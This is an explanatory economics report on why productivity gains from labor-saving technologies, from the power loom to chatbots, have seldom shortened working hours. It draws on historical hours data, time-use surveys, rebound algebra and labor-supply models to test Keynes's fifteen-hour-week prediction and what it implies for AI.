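# Why labor-saving technologies have seldom reduced working hours, and what this implies for AI

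## What is labor-saving technology, and where can the saved time go?

A labor-saving technology is a tool or method that reduces the hours of human work needed to produce one unit of output. Examples include the power loom, the washing machine, the spreadsheet and a chatbot that drafts letters. Since the Industrial Revolution, such technologies have multiplied productivity, meaning output per hour of work, many times over. People have taken some of that gain as free time, but much less than the growth in productivity would have allowed.

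The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave this expectation its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years people in "progressive countries" would live four to eight times as well, and he thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would then be enough work for most of them. He made the fairly modest assumptions that capital would grow by perhaps 2 percent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 percent, with no important wars or increase in population. He also expected that people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbors have, would be met before long. But he conceded that there might be no limit to relative needs, which people satisfy only by being ahead of others.

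Keynes chose fifteen hours because he thought people had worked for so long that they would need a little work to be content, and that they should share what remained as widely as possible. He did not calculate the figure from his growth rates. Full-time workers in the United States worked about 47 hours a week in 1930. For them to work fifteen hours and still be four to eight times richer, as he forecast, output per hour would have to rise about twelvefold to twenty-fivefold. It rose eightfold over the whole twentieth century, according to *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010). With the same share of people in jobs, an eightfold rise would allow a fifteen-hour week at two and a half times the old income, an unchanged week at eight times the old income, or something in between. Americans aged 25 to 54 ended up near the second outcome, with about as much leisure in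 2005 as in 1900 (Ramey, 2010).

### Four things that "more work" can mean

How wrong Keynes was depends partly on whose hours one counts. Hours per worker are the average paid hours of people who have a job. Hours per adult are hours per worker times the employment rate, so they also change when the share of adults with jobs changes. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) used household surveys, mostly from around 2005, and found that adults averaged 18.9 hours a week in high-income countries and 28.5 in low-income countries.

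The rich-country average of 18.9 hours a week is fairly close to Keynes's fifteen hours, but it includes students, pensioners and everyone else over 15 without a job. Frazis and Stewart (2014) calculate in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* that Americans who were at work in those years averaged about 39.5 hours. About three quarters of the gap in average hours between poor and rich countries comes from employment rates, and a quarter from the hours of people with jobs. Keynes wanted everyone to work a little, but in rich countries many people do no paid work and the rest work roughly a full week.

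Unpaid work further complicates the measurement of working hours. Bick and colleagues count unpaid hours on a family farm, because national accounts include the crop, but they leave out cleaning and child care at home. Economists call these household tasks home production, meaning unpaid work for one's own household that one could in principle pay someone else to do. When a parent takes a job and pays for day care, the statistics gain both the parent's and the carer's hours, though the total amount of work may hardly have changed. Historically, this effect is large. By Ramey's estimate, American women aged 25 to 54 added 18 hours of market work a week between 1900 and 2005. Someone looking only at their paid hours would conclude that a century of machinery had made them much busier.

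Counts of hours also don't measure work intensity, the effort or number of tasks per hour. Suppose a call-center agent goes from 40 calls a shift to 60 in the same hours. The shift may well be harder, but if software now does a third of the work on each call, the agent's effort may be unchanged. Productivity has risen by half either way. Intensity can also fall without changing recorded hours, when people spend part of their paid time on something other than work (on-the-job leisure). *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) mentions studies in which people report what they are doing whenever a beeper goes off, and these find notable amounts of non-work during working time.

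Someone who says that email or the vacuum cleaner "made people work more" might mean that people with jobs worked longer weeks, that more people had jobs, that people did more chores, or that their working hours became busier. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### Why researchers use time diaries

It is hard to measure working time accurately by asking people how many hours they worked last week. They have to decide what counts as work, remember every episode of it over seven days and add them up, all in a few seconds. When surveys ask people to estimate their time on nearly every activity in this way, the answers tend to add up to considerably more than the 168 hours in a week.

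A time diary records what a person did over one day. In the American Time Use Survey, for example, an interviewer telephones the respondent and goes through the previous day in order. The memory is fresh, and the activities must add up to 24 hours, so respondents cannot overstate the time spent on one activity without understating the time spent on another.

Measured housework time depends heavily on whether people estimate their hours or record them in a diary. Robinson and colleagues report a study from around 2000 in which the same people did both. Men estimated 23 hours of housework a week but recorded 10, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting chores that people did while mainly doing something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Errors this large could hide any effect of a washing machine on housework time.

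For paid work, a well-worded recall question seems to be good enough. Robinson and colleagues argued that workers overestimate their paid hours by 5 to 10 percent. Frazis and Stewart found that the averages in the table behind this claim could not all be right, because one set of them implied that men made up minus 14 percent of the sample. When they redid the comparison, questions about "usual" hours did produce answers that were too high, by as much as 3.7 hours a week. But answers about hours actually worked in the previous week were within 0.2 hours of the diaries on average.

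Diaries can also be wrong, because people forget, embellish, or fill a gap with what they normally do at that hour. *Measuring Time at Work* (1998) points out that a one-day diary also cannot show how long a person's week is. Researchers have to build a synthetic week from one person's Monday and another's Saturday, which gives a sound average but cannot show how many people work sixty-hour weeks.

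### Where a saved hour can go

Take an office worker whose monthly report used to need ten hours and now needs five. The other five hours can go to:

- free time, if she leaves earlier or takes longer breaks;
- more output, if she writes two reports;
- higher quality, if she checks figures that nobody had time to check before;
- new tasks, some of which, like correcting the software's mistakes, exist only because of the technology;
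- fewer workers, if her employer gives her a colleague's report as well and does not replace the colleague when he leaves;
- another person's workload, if twice as many reports now land on a manager who has to read them.

Only the first of these gives her time back. The fifth does reduce paid hours, but by eliminating a job. Keynes called this "technological unemployment" and regarded it as temporary. It occurs when people find ways to economize on labor faster than they find new uses for it.

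In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can do some of the tasks. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour a week. Of these users, 80 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks and 25 percent said they did more of the same task; some did both. Fewer than 10 percent said they took extra breaks or leisure. Nearly half of users reported better work, so part of the gain went into quality.

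Seventeen percent of users said that chatbots had also created extra work for them, mostly new kinds of tasks. Five percent of non-users said chatbots had created extra work for them too, and the share was 10 to 15 percent among teachers who did not use them. One new task for teachers is detecting homework written by AI, so some of the time students save seems to become extra work for teachers.

These are workers' own accounts of using the chatbots of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. The saving was also small, about 25 minutes on a day when someone used the tool, and people may find it much easier to turn a free afternoon into leisure than a free 25 minutes. Still, the saved time did not shorten the working week. In a later version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) ruled out any change in recorded hours larger than 2 percent two years after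 the launch of ChatGPT.

### How rebound works

Where the saved time goes depends on more than individual choices, because a cheaper product usually sells more. Economists use the term "rebound" for the rise in use of a good or service after it becomes cheaper to produce. This rise offsets part or all of the saving, and we can calculate how much with a few simplifying assumptions.

Suppose a trade makes $Q$ units and turns out $a$ units per hour, so that it uses $L = Q/a$ hours of labor. A new machine multiplies output per hour by a factor $g$. Assume that wages are the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls from $P$ to $P/g$. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price. If $e$ is constant, sales are proportional to $P^{-e}$, and dividing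 the price by $g$ multiplies sales by $g^{e}$. Each unit needs only $1/g$ of the old hours, so total hours become

$$L_{\text{new}} = L \times \frac{g^{e}}{g} = L \times g^{\,e-1}.$$

For a machine that doubles output per hour ($g = 2$), this gives:

| Elasticity $e$ | Price | Units sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

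Without any rebound, hours would have fallen to half their old level. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, extra sales offset about two fifths of that saving. At 1 they offset all of it, and at 1.5 the trade needs 41 percent more labor than before it got the machine.

The idea predates the algebra. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines and furnaces would raise Britain's consumption of coal. People now call this the Jevons paradox and apply it to labor by analogy, but Jevons himself reasoned from labor to fuel. He took it as already familiar that labor-saving machinery eventually increases employment, citing seamstresses who earned more after the sewing machine arrived. By the same reasoning, if a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and demand grows,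 until the greater number of furnaces more than offsets the coal that each one saves. He made an exception for coal used to heat homes, about a third of the total, because he thought people could simply burn less.

By 1893 the labor version was common enough that John A. Hobson described it as a statement people made "so frequently". He noted that it depends on demand, because making and maintaining the new machines creates fewer jobs than the machines displace. Otherwise, nobody would save anything by buying them. Employment can fully recover only if people buy more.

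The effect of productivity gains on jobs can change over an industry's life. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. Once demand was satiated, further productivity gains reduced the number of jobs. In terms of the formula, $e$ began above 1 and fell below it. Early job growth is therefore poor evidence of how the same technology will affect employment later.

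The assumption that wages are the only cost also matters. If wages make up half the cost of a unit and the other costs stay fixed, doubling output per hour cuts the price by only a quarter. Total hours then hold steady at a demand elasticity of about 2.4 instead of 1. Rebound is therefore weaker in trades where materials or equipment make up a large share of costs.

The formula also holds only if every extra unit still needs some human time. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies this condition to AI, stating that cheaper tasks expand an occupation when demand responds strongly to price and technology cannot easily replace the human part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that productivity gains from AI can raise employment or wages if demand keeps pace, but that otherwise firms may make the same output with fewer people.

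Something similar happens within a single job. In the model of *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a worker who gets better at one task spends more time on it if the job's tasks can substitute for one another, and less if each task has to reach a set level. For example, a writer who becomes faster will spend more of the day writing if the employer always wants more text, but will finish early and turn to something else if the job requires only one memo a week.

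The formula gives the trade's total hours, but not how long each person works. Take 100 people working 40 hours a week each. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total drops from 4,000 hours to about 2,830. The trade could keep all 100 people on a 28-hour week, or keep 71 of them on 40 hours and let 29 go. At an elasticity of 1.5, it could hire 41 more people or have the original 100 work nearly 57 hours each. Technology and demand are the same in each pair of outcomes, so which one occurs must depend on other factors, such as employers' costs, the law, union bargaining or what workers want.

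Lost hours in one trade need not reduce total work. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as many units when the price halves, so they spend 29 percent less on the product. The trade's hours also fall by 29 percent. If customers spend the savings on other things that people make at the same wage, that money pays for as many hours as the trade lost. In this simple case, however good the machines become, total paid work falls only if people take some of their higher purchasing power as time off. In practice, displaced workers may lack the skills for the new jobs, and the money may go to products that need little labor.

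## Have working hours fallen as productivity rose?

Paid hours have fallen a great deal per worker, much less per adult, and not at all per American aged 25 to 54. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year, because hours in England probably rose before they fell.

### Hours before the long decline

The historian Jan de Vries argued that northwestern Europe went through an "industrious revolution" before the Industrial Revolution. In his account, new consumer goods made households want more money, so they gave up leisure and did more paid work instead of making things at home. If he is right, hours began to rise before industrial machinery arrived, so the machinery cannot have caused the whole increase.

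The best-known figures come from criminal trials, where witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw an alleged crime. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, used such remarks from courts in London and the north of England as a crude substitute for a time diary. He gave more weight to times of day with few reports, allowed for sleep, and converted the share of witnesses who were at work into annual hours. He estimated that the English worked 2,576 hours in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. The last figure averages almost 65 hours a week over all 52 weeks of the year. Voth attributes most of the increase to extra working days, as people gave up religious holidays and "Saint Monday", the custom of taking Monday off.

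These estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase between 1760 and 1830 runs from 138 hours to 1,422. Voth's sample included only 19 to 35 farm workers in each period, although farming employed about half of the male labor force in the mid-eighteenth century. His witnesses were also mostly men, and the increase was much smaller for women in the London court records. The economists Clark and van der Werf inferred farm laborers' working days by dividing annual pay by daily wages, and found little change between 1260 and 1850. Hours probably rose for men in London, but the national increase could be large or close to nothing.

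Some estimates suggest that American working hours also rose in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Whaples cites a calculation that hours per farm worker rose by 11 to 18 percent between 1800 and 1850, and another that annual hours across the economy probably rose by about 10 percent over the century.

How much working hours appear to have fallen depends heavily on the starting year. Europeans with jobs now average about 1,600 hours a year, according to *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025). That is 52 percent below Voth's English figure for 1830, but only 38 percent below his figure for 1760.

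### The decline since 1870

The evidence is much better from the late nineteenth century. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, assembled the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming in fourteen countries. Five of them show the range:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000, men | 2000, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
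| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 39.0 |
| United Kingdom | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 38.9 |
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| Australia | 56.2 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 39.6 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 38.5 |

Across all fourteen countries, the average working week fell from 64.3 hours in 1870 to 40.1 for men and 36.3 for women in 2000. More than nine hours of that decline came between 1913 and 1929, when many countries introduced statutory working hours. Steady productivity growth alone would not produce such a sudden drop. Weekly figures also leave out holidays. Oisín Gilmore's chapter for the OECD names the shorter week and increased holidays as the two main parts of the decline in working hours.

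Huberman and Minns argue that the gap between American and European working hours has roots well before the 1970s, when many economists say it began. In 1870 Europeans had the longer week, at 65.9 hours against 58.5 in the United States, Canada and Australia, but their hours were already falling faster. By 2000, European men worked 39.2 hours and men in the other three countries 42.9. Huberman and Minns attribute Europe's faster decline to stronger labor movements, less inequality and, in some periods, faster wage growth. These factors do not fully explain why workers in the other three countries already worked so many hours in 1870, given how well they earned.

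Industrial hours make the fall look larger than it was for the average worker. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) estimate that employed Americans averaged 53 hours a week in 1900, several hours less than the usual figure for industry. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year and government employees 36, and together they made up 40 percent of the workforce. By 2005 the average for all workers was just under 38 hours, a fall of a little more than a quarter.

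Hours per person show a similar trend when the data cover enough countries. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) uses data for 25 countries in which annual hours per person fall by 0.46 percent a year between 1870 and 1998, or about 45 percent in total. The earliest data points are extrapolations for every country except the United Kingdom, so the starting level is partly guesswork. But hours also fall by 0.40 percent a year between 1950 and 1998, when the data are better, which suggests that the extrapolation does not create the trend. For the United States, Boppart and Krusell also compile weekly hours per worker outside farming, which fell by about 0.3 percent a year from 1830 to 2015. They explain the pattern with a theory in which people take a small part of each rise in pay as time off.

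If hours fall 0.46 percent a year, a 40-hour week shortens by less than two hours in a decade. An economic boom or a change in survey questions could easily hide a decline that small. This makes it difficult to tell whether any single technology caused the changes in working hours that followed its arrival.

### Why American hours per adult stopped falling

The main evidence against a steady decline comes from the United States after the Second World War. Annual hours per American aged 15 to 64 showed no trend between 1950 and 2013, and macroeconomists long treated constant hours as a basic fact that their models should match. Boppart and Krusell regard the American case as an exception. Canada had a similar plateau, but hours per person fell in most other rich countries. Hours per worker fell in the United States too, but hours per person stayed level because a growing share of adults had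 jobs. Most of the additional workers were women.

Ramey and Francis estimated that men aged 25 to 54 averaged 41.5 paid hours a week in 1950 and 36.8 in 2005, counting those without jobs as zero. Women of the same age went from 12.2 to 26.1. The average for the whole age group therefore rose from 26.6 to 31.3 hours, even though the typical job's workweek was getting shorter. From 1900 to 2005, the fall in men's hours and the rise in women's roughly cancelled out, and the overall average went from 29.6 to 31.3.

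If Ramey and Francis undercounted women's work in 1900, the error would affect their combined figure much less than their separate figures for men and women. Censuses of that era often overlooked women's unpaid work on family farms. Andreescu and colleagues stress this problem and find that in most regions women's employment was high in the early nineteenth century, fell, and then rose again. Ramey and Francis, however, started from a national total that includes the farm work of wives and children, and divided it among age groups and sexes. If they gave women too few hours, they gave someone else too many, which would exaggerate how far men's hours fell and women's rose.

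### How much more leisure do Americans have?

Paid hours can fall without giving anyone more free time, if people spend the hours in school or on housework instead. Ramey and Francis therefore calculated leisure as what remains of the 168 hours in a week after paid work, school, home production, commuting and personal care. They assumed 77 hours of personal care, mainly sleeping, eating and washing, and set commuting at 10 percent of work and school time. For Americans aged 14 and over, the weekly averages are:

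| | 1900 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 27.7 | 23.0 | −4.7 |
| School | 0.8 | 2.7 | +1.9 |
| Home production | 22.8 | 22.2 | −0.6 |
| Commuting | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 40.6 | +3.7 |

Leisure rose by 10 percent while output per hour rose about ninefold. Much of the early data on housework is thin. Using deliberately extreme assumptions, Ramey and Francis could lower their estimate of leisure in the early decades by three hours a week, and they say opposite assumptions would raise it by at least two. The century's gain would then be between about two and seven hours a week, which is still small compared with the growth in productivity.

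The gain in leisure went mainly to older people. People aged 65 and over had 14 more hours of leisure a week in 2005 than in 1900, though adjusting for better health might change that figure by up to two hours. Those aged 25 to 54 gained almost five hours by 1980 and then lost them. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 did 18 fewer hours of paid work but spent 18 more hours on school. An American born in 2000 can expect nearly 50 percent more hours of leisure after the age of 14 than one born in 1890, almost entirely because of longer life expectancy.

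In 2007, however, the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure among Americans aged 18 to 64 rose by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003, depending on which activities they counted. Ramey and Francis say their own estimate of the increase for the same group is somewhat smaller, but their table for ages 25 to 54 shows leisure falling from 34.2 hours a week in 1960 to 32.2 in 2005.

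They trace the disagreement mainly to three choices, one of which is how to classify child care. Both pairs of economists count playing with children as leisure, but Ramey and Francis count the rest of child care as home production, partly because Americans surveyed in 1985 rated their enjoyment of it at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 7 for their jobs and 8.8 for playing with children. This choice affects the trend only to the extent that parents' time on child care has changed.

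Ramey and Francis also chose not to count meals at work as work in the early years, which could affect their results considerably. According to IZA World of Labor, the average American man worked 42 hours a week in 1965, or 51 including commuting and breaks. More recent figures are 36 and 40, so working time fell by 6 hours on the narrow definition and 11 on the broad one.

The last choice is which data to use for paid hours. Ramey and Francis used a large government labor survey, while Aguiar and Hurst used time diaries. Boppart and Krusell mention that time-use data show postwar American hours falling while the standard series stays flat, so the difference in sources alone could account for part of the gap.

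Schooling and age limits matter less here than one might expect. Aguiar and Hurst left out people over 65, whose leisure grew most. That should have made their estimate smaller. Schooling mainly affects the comparison with 1900, where counting it as free time would raise the century's gain in leisure from under four hours to almost six.

Neither average describes the typical person very well. IZA World of Labor reports that between 1985 and 2005, men who had not finished high school gained eight hours of leisure a week, while men with a college degree lost six. Some of the less educated men's added leisure presumably came from losing work rather than from the shorter workweek Keynes predicted.

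### Do people in richer countries work less?

Another way to test the premise is to compare countries at one point in time. *Global Working Hours* (2025), by the economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez, combines labor force surveys from 160 countries that hold 97 percent of the world's population. For 86 of these countries, it also provides series that cover more than 20 years. It counts unpaid farm work as work, but not housework. Worldwide, 59 percent of people aged 15 and over have a job, and they work an average of 43 hours a week, or about 25 hours per adult when those without jobs are included.

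A country's income is a poor guide to its working hours. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives averages of 23 hours per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income countries. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) lists France, South Africa and Afghanistan among the countries with the lowest hours, and Madagascar, Vietnam and China among those with the highest. Bick and colleagues, who studied fewer countries, had found a much steeper drop from poor countries to rich ones. The two data sets give similar hours for rich countries but differ by more than five hours for poor ones, where much work is irregular and unpaid. A revised abstract by Gethin now says that hours decline slightly with income overall.

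The peak in middle-income countries comes from hours per worker. Farm workers average around 40 hours a week at every level of development, while factory and service workers in middle-income countries average around 50, so hours rise as people leave farming. The early increase in England was similar, except that in Voth's small samples hours grew within farming and trade but not in manufacturing.

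As countries develop, men's hours per worker fall and more women take paid jobs. Gethin and Saez's central finding is that, among adults aged 20 to 59, these changes offset each other in many countries, including the United States. Teenagers and older people do work less as countries develop, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions. Once they account for school attendance and pension coverage, national income no longer predicts how much either group works.

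Gethin and Saez conclude that social choices reduce working time and growth does not. The evidence for the effect of social choices is good, but the data do not establish that growth has no effect. Schools and pensions are expensive, and productivity growth enables a country to keep its teenagers in class and support people who have stopped working. By holding both constant, Gethin and Saez may be removing two of the main ways higher income reduces hours. Women's employment also cannot rise forever to offset the decline in men's work. Boppart and Krusell expected American hours per person to resume their decline once women's employment stopped rising.

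People work less in countries with high taxes on labor, and hours within countries tend to fall as these taxes rise, but Gethin and Saez find that the relationship disappears when they account for working-time regulation and the share of workers in formal jobs. People work about 20 percent fewer hours in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, than in countries with none. Going from no formal employment to all formal employment is associated with a drop in hours of almost half. These are correlations, and a population that wants more free time may well vote for stricter rules. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that each worker simply chooses their hours based on the tax rate.

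### The United States and Europe up to 2025

American and European trends in working hours have partly reversed since about 2000. *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* (Birinci, Karabarbounis and See, 2026) compares hours per person of working age in the United States and twenty other rich countries up to 2019. The average for the other countries was 99 percent of the American level in the 1970s, 85 percent in the 1990s and 92 percent in the 2010s. American hours per person peaked in the early 2000s and then fell, while hours rose in many of the other countries.

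Higher employment explains all of the recent catch-up. Hours per worker in the other countries fell slightly relative to the United States, but the share of people with jobs grew much more. Birinci and colleagues attribute the American decline mainly to better benefits for people without jobs, above all Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. This explanation comes from a model of how people respond to benefits, so it is less certain than the decline itself.

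In the estimates by Andreescu and colleagues, which run to 2025, Europe's 1,600 hours per worker correspond to roughly 35 hours a week for 47 weeks a year. They also find that an hour of work produces about the same in the United States as in Germany, France or Sweden. Americans have 20 to 30 percent more output per head than the leading European countries, and on these figures the entire difference comes from longer hours.

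### How accurate is "seldom reduced"?

Working hours have fallen for people with jobs, so the "seldom" in this report's title is wrong for them. The full-time week became much shorter in every country that Huberman and Minns studied, and Andreescu and colleagues estimate that annual hours per worker worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025. Their figures before 1960 come mostly from manufacturing, so the 1800 estimate may be too high, but hours clearly fell.

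The claim holds up better for adults in their main working years and for recent decades. Andreescu and colleagues place most of the reduction in hours between 1860 and 1980. In Huberman and Minns's fourteen countries, the average full-time week was 40.1 hours in 1980, and men still averaged 40.1 hours in 2000. The decline in full-time hours had therefore largely stopped, at least for men, by the time computers spread through offices.

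Hours have fallen far less than productivity has risen. Andreescu and colleagues calculate that output per hour worldwide grew 24-fold between 1800 and 2025, and output per person 15-fold. They describe this as taking 35 to 40 percent of the gain as leisure, since people could have had 24 times the output if they had kept their old hours. That works out to about 10 percent fewer hours and 80 percent more output per person for each doubling of productivity. They warn against treating this ratio as a law, because it depended on political struggles over working time. But if it held, going from the 47-hour week of 1930 to Keynes's fifteen hours would take about eleven doublings, or a two-thousandfold increase in output per hour.

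## Why do higher wages not simply buy free time?

A higher wage makes free time easier to afford, but it also makes each hour off cost more in lost pay. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, and her wage doubles to $40. She could now earn her old $800 in 20 hours. Being richer tends to make her work less, which is called the income effect. But a four-hour afternoon off now costs her $160 in lost pay instead of $80, which tends to make her work more. This is called the substitution effect.

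To separate the two effects, suppose that instead of the raise she inherits a trust that pays her $800 a week. If she keeps working 40 hours she has $1,600 a week, exactly as with the raise, but an hour off still costs her only $20. Economists often assume that someone in her position chooses her weekly hours $h$ to maximize

$$\log(wh + a) + 1.8\,\log(112 - h),$$

where $w$ is her hourly wage, $a$ is her weekly unearned income and 112 is the number of hours she is awake. The logarithm means that a 1 percent rise in spending is worth as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor. The weight of 1.8 on free time makes her choose 40 hours at the start. The solution is

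$$h = \frac{112 - 1.8\,a/w}{2.8}.$$

With the trust, she works about 14 hours a week. With the raise, she has no unearned income, so the wage drops out of the formula and she still works 40 hours. Being richer would by itself cut her week by about 26 hours, but each hour off now means giving up more pay, which raises her hours by the same amount.

So the trust gives her roughly Keynes's fifteen-hour week, while the raise gives her no extra free time. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes’s vision*, reports a suggestion by the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo that the leisured elite of the 1920s may have misled Keynes. A gentleman in Bloomsbury who lived off his capital lost no income by spending the day at his club. A partner at a New York law firm today may be just as rich, but she loses a large fee for every hour she takes off.

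### How fast should hours fall?

The cancellation is exact because of the preferences the models assume. Most macroeconomic models use preferences that Robert King, Charles Plosser and Sergio Rebelo described in 1988, in which satisfaction depends on consumption $c$ multiplied by a decreasing function of hours worked, $v(h)$. The pay a person would want for giving up an hour of free time then rises in proportion to her spending. If her wage doubles and she keeps her hours, her spending doubles, so an hour off is worth twice as much to her and also costs her twice as much in lost pay. She has no reason to change her hours, which fits the postwar decades, when American working hours stayed flat.

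To allow for falling hours, Boppart and Krusell replace $v(h)$ with $v(h\,c^{\nu/(1-\nu)})$. When $\nu$ is above zero, each hour of work feels a little longer to a richer person, so the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect. If productivity grows by a factor $\gamma$ each year, hours change by a factor $\gamma^{-\nu}$ and consumption by $\gamma^{1-\nu}$. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives the standard case. Under some technical conditions, they prove that no other stable preferences allow hours to fall at a constant rate while productivity and consumption grow at constant rates.

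They take 2 percent productivity growth and a 0.4 percent annual fall in hours as rough long-run averages, which gives a $\nu$ of about 0.2. Each doubling of productivity then cuts hours by 13 percent and raises consumption by 74 percent. Halving hours requires five doublings, a 32-fold rise in productivity, which would take about 175 years at 2 percent growth.

They chose $\nu$ to match the decline, so the decline is not independent evidence for their theory. Other preferences can produce a similar decline. Bick and colleagues, for example, assume that people need a minimum amount of consumption, so the poor must work long hours to get it. Suppose the worker above needs $400 a week to survive and gets satisfaction only from what she spends beyond that. The table compares her weekly hours with those of someone who has a $\nu$ of 0.2 and starts from the same point.

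| Hourly wage | With a $400 minimum need | With ν = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 66 | 66 |
| $20 | 53 | 57 |
| $40 | 46 | 50 |
| $80 | 43 | 43 |
| $160 | 42 | 38 |
| $320 | 41 | 33 |

The hours of the person with the minimum need fall faster at first, but after an eightfold rise in wages both people work 43 hours. Her hours then level off near 40, because the minimum need matters less as she gets richer, while the other person's keep falling. Boppart and Krusell doubt that a minimum need can produce a decline as steady as the one they find over 150 years, but they call this an open question. Men's full-time hours have barely changed since 1980, which fits the minimum-need version better.

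Boppart and Krusell's theory also seems to imply that well-paid people work less than badly paid ones, but economists commonly think they work more. Boppart and Krusell cite a 2014 study by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, which found that higher wages went with shorter hours after allowing for age and year. Its estimates imply a $\nu$ of 0.18. If high earners do work more, the theory could still hold. For example, people who mind effort least may both study harder and work longer, and some jobs may pay more per hour to those who work long hours.

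### What Keynes's fifteen hours required

Huberman and Minns put the full-time week in 1929 at 47 hours in Britain and 48 in the United States. If productivity grows 2 percent a year for a century, it rises 7.2-fold. For a 47-hour week to shrink to fifteen hours over that time, $\nu$ has to be

$$\nu = \frac{\ln(47/15)}{100 \times \ln 1.02} \approx 0.58,$$

almost three times the estimate from the historical data. Starting from 48 hours gives 0.59.

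But on those figures, people in 2030 would be only 2.3 times as rich as in 1930, whereas Keynes forecast four to eight times. In *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?* (in *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, 2008), Freeman reads the 2 percent as growth in income per head. If income rises eightfold while hours fall to fifteen a week, productivity must rise 25-fold, and the required $\nu$ is only 0.35, or 0.45 if income rises fourfold. Keynes therefore overestimated how much of a raise people would take as time off by a factor of two or three. Boppart and Krusell call him "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction.

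Small changes in $\nu$ make a large difference when extrapolating this far. If $\nu$ is 0.2, reaching a fifteen-hour week requires a 300-fold rise in productivity, which would take nearly three centuries at 2 percent annual growth. The worldwide ratio that Andreescu and colleagues calculated corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.15, which requires the two-thousandfold rise mentioned earlier.

### Why people keep choosing income

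A value for $\nu$ describes how people respond to higher pay without explaining it. One common special case helps here. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to $c^{-\sigma}$ as consumption rises, and that $\theta$ measures how strongly people adjust their hours to a temporary change in pay. Then

$$\nu = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma + 1/\theta}.$$

Hours fall only if $\sigma$ is above 1, which means doubling a person's spending cuts the value of her next dollar by more than half. In a later model with Jonna Olsson, Boppart and Krusell set $\sigma$ to 1.7 and $\theta$ to 0.5, which gives a $\nu$ of 0.19.

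New goods can keep the value of an extra dollar from falling as incomes rise. In 1930, someone with eight times the average income could buy more coats and a bigger house, but not antibiotics or a cheap flight to another continent. Keynes expected people's absolute needs to be met before long. That prediction is more plausible if the list of things to buy stays fixed. It is hard to say how much of his error this explains, because nobody can observe how long people would work today if shops sold only the goods of 1930.

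People may also like their jobs. *Why Hasn't Economic Progress Lowered Work Hours More?* (Cowen, 2017) contrasts two explanations for the long working week. If people work mainly to keep ahead of their neighbors, much of the measured rise in living standards is illusory. If they work because they enjoy it more than one might think, the gains are real, and income figures may even understate them. Cowen favors the view that the gains are real in a 2016 summary of his lecture on the question, published on Marginal Revolution under the same title.

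Ramey and Francis used enjoyment ratings in which jobs scored higher than routine child care. These ratings suggest that work is fairly pleasant, but they are averages over all working time, and a decision to work less depends on how people feel about the last few hours of the week. Enjoyment also explains why hours are long better than it explains why they fell so slowly. To offset the effect of a century of raises, work would have had to become steadily more pleasant. That is believable for an office worker whose grandfather mined coal, but less so for one whose parents also worked in offices.

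In his lecture Cowen also gives the substitution effect more weight than the income effect. This seems wrong over the long run, since hours per worker would then have risen with wages unless something else pushed them down. It may fit some groups better. Harford notes that the best educated and highest-paid Americans were an exception to the general rise in leisure between 1965 and 2005. They would have lost the most pay by taking an hour off, and they probably had some of the most interesting jobs.

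Some costs rise along with wages. Suppose $270 of the worker's original $800 goes to rent, and her rent doubles when her wage does while other prices stay the same. She now needs $1,070 a week to live as before, which takes her about 27 hours instead of 20, because her rent still takes as many hours of work as it did before the raise. The same can happen with child care or schooling, because much of their price is other people's wages.

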